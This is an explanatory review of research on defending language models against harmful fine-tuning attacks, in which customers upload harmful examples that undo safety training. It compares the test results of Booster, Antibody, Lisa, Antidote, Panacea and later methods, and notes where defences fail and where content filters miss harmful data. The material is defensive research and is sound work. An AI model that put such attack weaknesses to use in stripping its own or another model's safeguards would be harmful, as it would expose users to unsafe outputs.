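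These tests also show roughly how much the results vary by chance. Setting either λ or the step size to zero removes the penalty and turns Booster into standard training, yet the harmful scores were 27.0 and 31.8, compared with 33.7 in the main test. Differences of a few points between methods therefore mean little, but the drop from 33.7 to 8.3 is much larger than this variation.

The extra gradients increased safety training time from 0.54 to 1.86 hours and peak memory use from 49.33 GB to 57.86 GB. RepNoise needed more of both, at 2.69 hours and 72.47 GB. Huang and colleagues argue that the provider needs the extra time and memory only once, and the resulting model can then serve "millions of fine-tuning requests" with no further overhead. That is a fair answer for a large service, but a provider that updates its base model often would have to repeat the safety training each time.

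### Combining Booster with Vaccine or Lisa

A single objective can combine Vaccine's safety loss with Booster's penalty. In a test with 500 safety examples instead of the usual 5,000, the harmful score averaged over five upload sizes was 62.12 for Vaccine, 45.08 for Booster and 41.20 for the combination. The combination was 0.74 points less accurate than Booster alone, and its lower harmful score is a small gain for the extra pass through the model that each step needs.

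Adding Lisa helped much more. On GSM8K, the harmful score, averaged over harmful ratios from 5 to 20%, was 11.48 for Booster, 10.38 for Lisa and 1.88 for both together. At 20%, it was 17.3 for Booster alone and 1.8 for both. Average accuracy fell from 18.05% with Booster alone to 13.83% with both, though Lisa alone was lower still, at 12.00%. The two may work well together because Booster slows the learning of harmful answers and Lisa repeatedly restores the safe ones.

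### Antibody, a successor from 2026

Antibody, a method from researchers at Monash University, builds on Booster and adds a defence during fine-tuning. It uses the same penalty as Booster but adapts the penalty's weight at every step. The weight falls when the gradient of the safety loss already points towards a flatter region and rises when the two directions conflict. If they are unrelated, the weight is 5, Booster's default. A further term trains the model to refuse harmful questions even after a simulated harmful step.

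During fine-tuning, *Antibody* gives each user example a score:

*r* = log( probability of the uploaded answer / probability of a generic refusal )

A safety-trained model should assign a higher probability to a refusal than to a harmful answer, so harmful examples in the upload should get low scores. The method converts the scores in each batch into weights that add up to 1 and trains less on examples with low weights. For instance, in a batch of two examples with scores of 2 and −2, the weights would be about 0.98 and 0.02.

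On SST2 with 20% harmful data, the harmful score for Llama2-7B was 36.29 with standard training, 14.31 with Booster and 1.48 with Antibody. An ablation on GSM8K added Antibody's parts one at a time. The adaptive penalty lowered the score from 23.94 to 13.02, the example weights lowered it to 4.44, and the refusal term lowered it to 1.24. With a constant penalty weight, Antibody still scored 2.15, compared with 9.06 for Booster, so most of its advantage there comes from the example weights and the refusal term. Adding the adaptive penalty weight to Booster also lowered its harmful score on AGNEWS from 15.88 to 8.97.

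Antibody is less clearly ahead of Booster and Lisa combined. On Llama2-7B, Antibody's average harmful score over three tasks was 1.32, compared with 1.84 for the pair, but on Gemma2-9B the pair did better, scoring 2.72 to Antibody's 4.71. On AlpacaEval, Lisa alone had the lowest harmful score, 11.44 compared with Antibody's 24.18. Antibody also breaks down at high learning rates and makes every fine-tuning request take longer, with the time rising from 0.26 to 0.46 hours in the paper's test.

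Scores in the Booster and *Antibody* papers are not comparable. For the same model, task and harmful ratio, standard training scored 61.7 in the Booster paper but 36.29 in *Antibody*. The *Antibody* experiments used different data and larger batches, which meant fewer training steps. Huang and colleagues state that the harmful examples in their safety training were different from those in the user's data, but *Antibody* reports that the datasets used for Booster and other earlier work overlap between safety training, attack and test. Such an overlap would favour a defence that trains on harmful examples. It cannot account for all of Booster's benefit, because Booster still cut the harmful score by more than half on SST2 when the Monash researchers used separate datasets.

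## How well the defences hold up: the survey and later tests

Defences are hard to compare across papers because the data and settings differ. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) surveyed the field in *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* and have since revised the survey to include work up to February 2026.

### How the survey sorts the defences

Huang searched Google Scholar for phrases such as "harmful fine-tuning" and "tampering attack" and chose a starting set of early papers, including Vaccine and Lisa. Huang then looked for newer papers that cited them and checked reference lists for anything missing. Huang alone collected the papers and first sorted them into categories, which the co-authors then checked. The survey's appendix lists the reliance on one person for these steps and the choice of search terms as possible sources of bias.

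The survey groups defences by when the provider acts. The earliest stage is pre-training, when a model learns from a huge body of text. Removing harmful text then leaves less harmful knowledge for fine-tuning to bring back, but it can't help a model the provider has already trained.

Defences applied during safety training, such as Vaccine and Booster, need extra work only once. A newer type, the collapse trap, prepares a model so that training on harmful data destroys its general abilities. The model might then answer "What is 1+1?" by repeating the word "error". This makes it useless to an attacker, but also to a customer who uploaded harmful examples by accident.

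Defences applied during fine-tuning add work to every fine-tuning request. Some keep the model close to its safety-trained state, and some mix in safety data. Lisa does both. Others filter the uploaded data or change the system prompt, the instructions a model reads before each question. One method fine-tunes with a general prompt and adds a safety prompt only when the model is in use.

Defences applied after fine-tuning repair the finished model. They don't depend on how the damage arose, so Huang and colleagues expect them to work whether the customer's data was harmful or harmless. But the provider has to repair each customer's model separately, and the repair can undo some of what the model learned from the customer's data.

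Huang and colleagues also describe two outcomes that would solve the problem. In one, the model learns the harmful examples in an upload perfectly but still refuses all other harmful questions. In the other, it cannot learn the examples, and its loss on them stays high even after fine-tuning. The survey lists Vaccine and TAR among the attempts to make harmful data unlearnable, but reports no successful attempt to stop harmful answers from generalising. Stopping this would be valuable because, in the Booster experiments, training on some harmful answers also made unseen ones more likely.

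### Untested attacks and imperfect filters

One of the survey's tables lists 31 defences and the attacks that their authors tested. For 28 of them, the tests covered only the basic attacks, which use plain harmful examples or ordinary harmless data. Ten of these 28 papers tested only harmful data, ten tested only harmless data, and eight tested both, including the papers on Vaccine, Lisa and Booster. Because the tests differ so much, Huang and colleagues decline to say which type of defence works best against which attack.

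An alternative is to filter the data that customers upload, which the survey notes OpenAI and Google already do. When Huang and colleagues tested the BeaverTails classifier as a filter, it missed 7.71% of harmful data and wrongly removed 3.64% of harmless data. At those rates, if 100 of 1,000 uploaded examples were harmful, the filter would leave about 8 harmful examples and remove about 33 harmless ones. In the Vaccine experiments, ten harmful examples in a thousand made no clear difference to a safety-trained model, so this filter might prevent most of the damage from plain harmful data. But Virus, a 2025 paper that Hu co-wrote, showed that a provider cannot rely on filtering alone.

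The same classifier produces the group's harmful scores, so those scores contain some misjudged answers too.

### Faster and longer fine-tuning: Antidote

In *Antidote*, Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024) tested whether earlier defences still work when the provider changes the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) or the number of epochs (passes through the data). The table shows results for Llama2-7B after 20 epochs on 5,000 GSM8K examples, 20% of them harmful. Each cell gives the harmful score, with accuracy in brackets.

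| Learning rate | Standard training | Vaccine | Lisa | Antidote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 70.3 (14.0%) | 66.0 (10.9%) | 55.0 (5.7%) | 61.8 (11.2%) |
| 0.00001 | 80.1 (23.1%) | 79.4 (25.5%) | 64.4 (13.6%) | 65.6 (17.5%) |
| 0.0001 | 77.8 (21.9%) | 80.6 (24.2%) | 73.2 (21.9%) | 65.3 (16.1%) |
| 0.001 | 79.8 (23.3%) | 77.5 (25.8%) | 77.3 (24.7%) | 68.8 (20.4%) |

Vaccine made little difference at any of these rates, and at 0.0001 its harmful score was higher than with standard training. Lisa kept the harmful score down while the model learned little mathematics, but most of the protection disappeared when accuracy caught up with standard training. Training for more epochs had the same effect, with Lisa's harmful score rising from 54.8 after 5 epochs to 75.0 after 40 as accuracy rose from 4.5% to 24.4%.

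According to the paper, providers need high learning rates and many epochs for good accuracy. The table supports this for Lisa, but standard training was as accurate at a learning rate of 0.00001 as at 0.001.

Antidote leaves both training stages alone and prunes the finished model, which means setting some of its weights to zero. To choose them, it runs harmful questions and answers through the model and scores each weight:

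score = |weight| × size of the input that the weight receives, averaged over the harmful dataset

Antidote scores each weight by multiplying its size by the size of its inputs. For example, a weight of 0.5 whose inputs have size 4 scores 2, while a weight of 2 whose inputs have size 0.1 scores 0.2. Antidote then removes the weights with the highest scores, on the theory that they matter most for producing harmful answers.

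On SST2, averaged over harmful ratios from 0 to 50%, the harmful score was 73.52 with standard training, 73.68 with Vaccine, 63.80 with Lisa and 60.88 with Antidote. The model repaired by Antidote therefore still gave unsafe answers to about six in ten harmful questions. Its accuracy was 93.05%, compared with 95.00% for standard training. Antidote's advantage over Lisa came from heavily contaminated uploads. At 50% harmful data, Antidote scored 64.5 and Lisa 72.1, but at 5% their scores were equal. Pruning took less than three minutes and did not raise peak memory use.

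Pruning more weights makes the model safer but less accurate. Raising the share removed from 1% to 25% lowered the harmful score from 73.6 to 57.0 and accuracy from 94.95% to 80.05%. The paper's stated default is 20%, but its main SST2 result matches the one for 10%.

The evidence that Antidote finds specifically harmful weights is thin. When the researchers scored the weights on the harmless part of the user's data instead of on harmful examples, the average harmful score rose only from 67.35 to 68.48. Ranking weights by size alone gave 72.1, compared with 69.4 when they used 5,000 harmful examples. Much of the benefit may come from disturbing the fine-tuned model by removing large weights, regardless of which ones.

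### Noise as a repair: Panacea

The Panacea experiments support the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues, who include Huang, first fine-tuned models on data that was 10% harmful. With Vaccine and RepNoise, the harmful score rose more slowly but kept rising as training went on. The researchers then added random noise to the weights of a fine-tuned model, and its harmful score fell even though the noise didn't target harmful weights. The noise also damaged the model's other abilities. At the strongest level tested, accuracy on the user's task was 0.7%.

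Panacea replaces the noise with a calculated change to the weights, ε. At each fine-tuning step, it finds the change of a fixed size ρ that most increases the loss on a harmful dataset, *h*:

ε = ρ × ∇*h*(*w*) / ‖∇*h*(*w*)‖

This is the harmful step that Booster simulates, but in the opposite direction. Training then aims to make the following quantity as large as possible, where *g* is the loss on the user's data and λ is a weight:

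λ [ *h*(*w* + ε) − *h*(*w*) ] − *g*(*w*)

The model therefore learns the user's task while becoming more sensitive to the change. When training ends, the provider adds the last ε to the weights, which should make harmful answers much less likely. Without this step, the harmful score was 44.3 instead of 20.1, so the step accounts for nearly all of the benefit.

The table compares harmful scores for Llama2-7B after fine-tuning on 1,000 GSM8K examples. The last column averages accuracy over five harmful ratios from 0 to 20%.

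| Method | No harmful data | 10% harmful | 20% harmful | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 5.2 | 45.8 | 67.0 | 15.8% |
| Vaccine | 2.3 | 25.4 | 55.2 | 13.6% |
| Booster | 4.6 | 42.3 | 69.3 | 17.3% |
| Antidote | 2.3 | 27.2 | 35.3 | 16.3% |
| Panacea | 1.8 | 20.1 | 34.8 | 16.2% |

Booster did little better than standard training at 10% and slightly worse at 20%. The Booster paper's appendix reports a harmful score of only 9.5 at 10% for the same model, task and number of examples. One possible reason for the difference is the learning rate of 0.00002, twice the rate the survey gives for the group's fine-tuning experiments. If so, Booster's protection depends heavily on a setting that providers may want to change for each task.

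In most of these experiments, the defence, the attack and the test all draw on BeaverTails. Wang and colleagues also addressed this weakness, in a test that took the harmful uploads and the test questions from two other collections. With 10% harmful data, the harmful score was 84.81 for standard training, 73.65 for Vaccine and 41.73 for Panacea. At 5%, Panacea's score was 11.73. Panacea's protection carries over to unfamiliar data but weakens quickly as the harmful share grows. Panacea also computes two extra gradients at every step, and the provider has to repeat that work for each customer.

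### Comparisons from 2026

Newer papers usually include the Georgia Tech defences as baselines. In *Surgery*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested Lisa on models that already had safety training from their developers, which is closer to commercial practice than the group's early experiments. They fine-tuned each model on 1,000 GSM8K examples, 10% of them harmful. Lisa lowered the harmful score from 27.6 to 14.8 for Llama3-8B and from 27.3 to 17.2 for Qwen2.5-14B, but raised it from 27.3 to 32.2 for Gemma2-9B. Surgery, the paper's own defence, scored between 8.2 and 11.3 on the three models. It acts on attention heads, the parts of a model that relate words to one another, by penalising a pattern of attention that the researchers associate with learning harmful answers. Huang also co-authored this paper.

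On Llama3-8B, Lisa held up well as the upload grew from 500 to 2,500 examples, with harmful scores between 13.4 and 16.5. A learning rate ten times higher raised its harmful score to 27.9, which fits the *Antidote* result. But accuracy fell sharply at that rate, to 14.7% with Lisa and 8.7% with standard training, so a provider would have no reason to use that rate.

Lisa added much more overhead here than in the original paper. Liu and colleagues measured a training time of 0.42 hours, compared with 0.19 for standard training, and an extra 51.1 GB of memory use. They trained all of the model's weights, whereas the Georgia Tech group mostly used LoRA, a less demanding method that trains a small set of added weights. Lisa's penalty compares the current weights with an earlier copy, and that copy is far larger when all the weights are trained.

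Vaccine and Booster also did poorly against full training in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026). The researchers trained all the weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B on three harmful datasets and tested each resulting model on three sets of harmful questions, for nine comparisons. Vaccine produced more unsafe answers than standard training in eight and tied in the ninth. Booster did better than standard training in three, by at most 3.2 percentage points. In one comparison, the rate of unsafe answers was 56.0% with standard training, 72.6% with Vaccine, 57.4% with Booster and 18.2% with PATCHER, the paper's own defence. PATCHER simulates many steps of harmful training and reuses the result over several updates to save computation.

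These tests used one small model and concern open-weight models, which anyone can download and train as they like. In the survey, Huang and colleagues say they are pessimistic about defending such models because the attacker controls the training. The tests do not show that Vaccine and Booster fail in a fine-tuning service, where the provider chooses the settings. But the tests suggest that a provider who trains all the weights should not rely on results obtained with LoRA.

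Researchers disagree about how much to expect from defences applied during safety training. Wang and colleagues conclude that acting before fine-tuning is probably not the best approach. Qi et al. found that RepNoise and TAR "can become much less effective" under some conditions. In the survey, Huang and colleagues call these claims "very controversial" but offer no counter-evidence. They still see a role for safety training and recommend designing defences that span several stages. The gains from combining defences vary. Booster and Lisa did far better together than separately on GSM8K, but adding Vaccine to Antidote lowered the average harmful score only from 63.43 to 60.97.

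### The cost to reasoning: Safety Tax

A simpler remedy would be to repeat the safety training after fine-tuning. According to the survey, providers usually avoid this because it takes too much computation for each customer and may damage what the model has just learned. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of damage in reasoning models, which learn to write out long chains of thought before they answer. They applied safety training after reasoning training, with no harmful fine-tuning involved.

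The researchers started with s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built on Qwen-32B-instruct, and trained it for five epochs on 1,000 safety examples. They compared two datasets. Their own dataset, DirectRefusal, pairs each harmful question with a short, fixed piece of reasoning and a refusal. SafeChain, from earlier work, contains long chains of thought. They then tested the model on competition mathematics (AIME24 and MATH500) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

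| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average accuracy | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.67% | 40.40% | 65.20% | 40.76% | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 40.00% | 58.59% | 91.60% | 63.40% | 60.4 |
| Then DirectRefusal | 13.33% | 35.35% | 48.80% | 32.49% | 0.8 |
| Then SafeChain | 30.00% | 51.52% | 87.40% | 56.31% | 30.8 |

Reasoning training raised average accuracy by more than 22 points but also more than tripled the harmful score. DirectRefusal almost eliminated unsafe answers but left the model worse at reasoning than it was before reasoning training. SafeChain lowered accuracy by only 7.09 points, but the harmful score was still nearly twice the original model's. Huang and colleagues call this loss of reasoning ability the safety tax.

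In two other reasoning models built on the same base, the size of the tax depended on how well the safety data suited the model. With DirectRefusal, both lost about 15 points on GPQA. With SafeChain, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B lost only 1.01 points, perhaps because a related DeepSeek model had generated the SafeChain data. SafeChain also improved safety less than DirectRefusal did, lowering the harmful score from 50.7 to 42.1. It reduced LIMO-32B's GPQA accuracy from 49.49% to 41.41% without making the model safer, and the harmful score rose from 29.5 to 30.5.

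Huang and colleagues say the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training, but they tested only two datasets and one training method, supervised fine-tuning. Later researchers have tried to reduce the tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one approach that freezes the weights most important for reasoning during safety training. It also cites evidence that shorter reasoning in the safety data can improve the trade-off, so DirectRefusal's brevity may not be why it harmed reasoning so much.

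*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) found that existing remedies reduced the loss but still left a slight one. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax as the drop in reasoning performance from the model's level before safety training. Its method first uses supervised fine-tuning to teach the model to reason about safety, then selects examples of moderate difficulty, and finally trains the model with rewards that a program can check.
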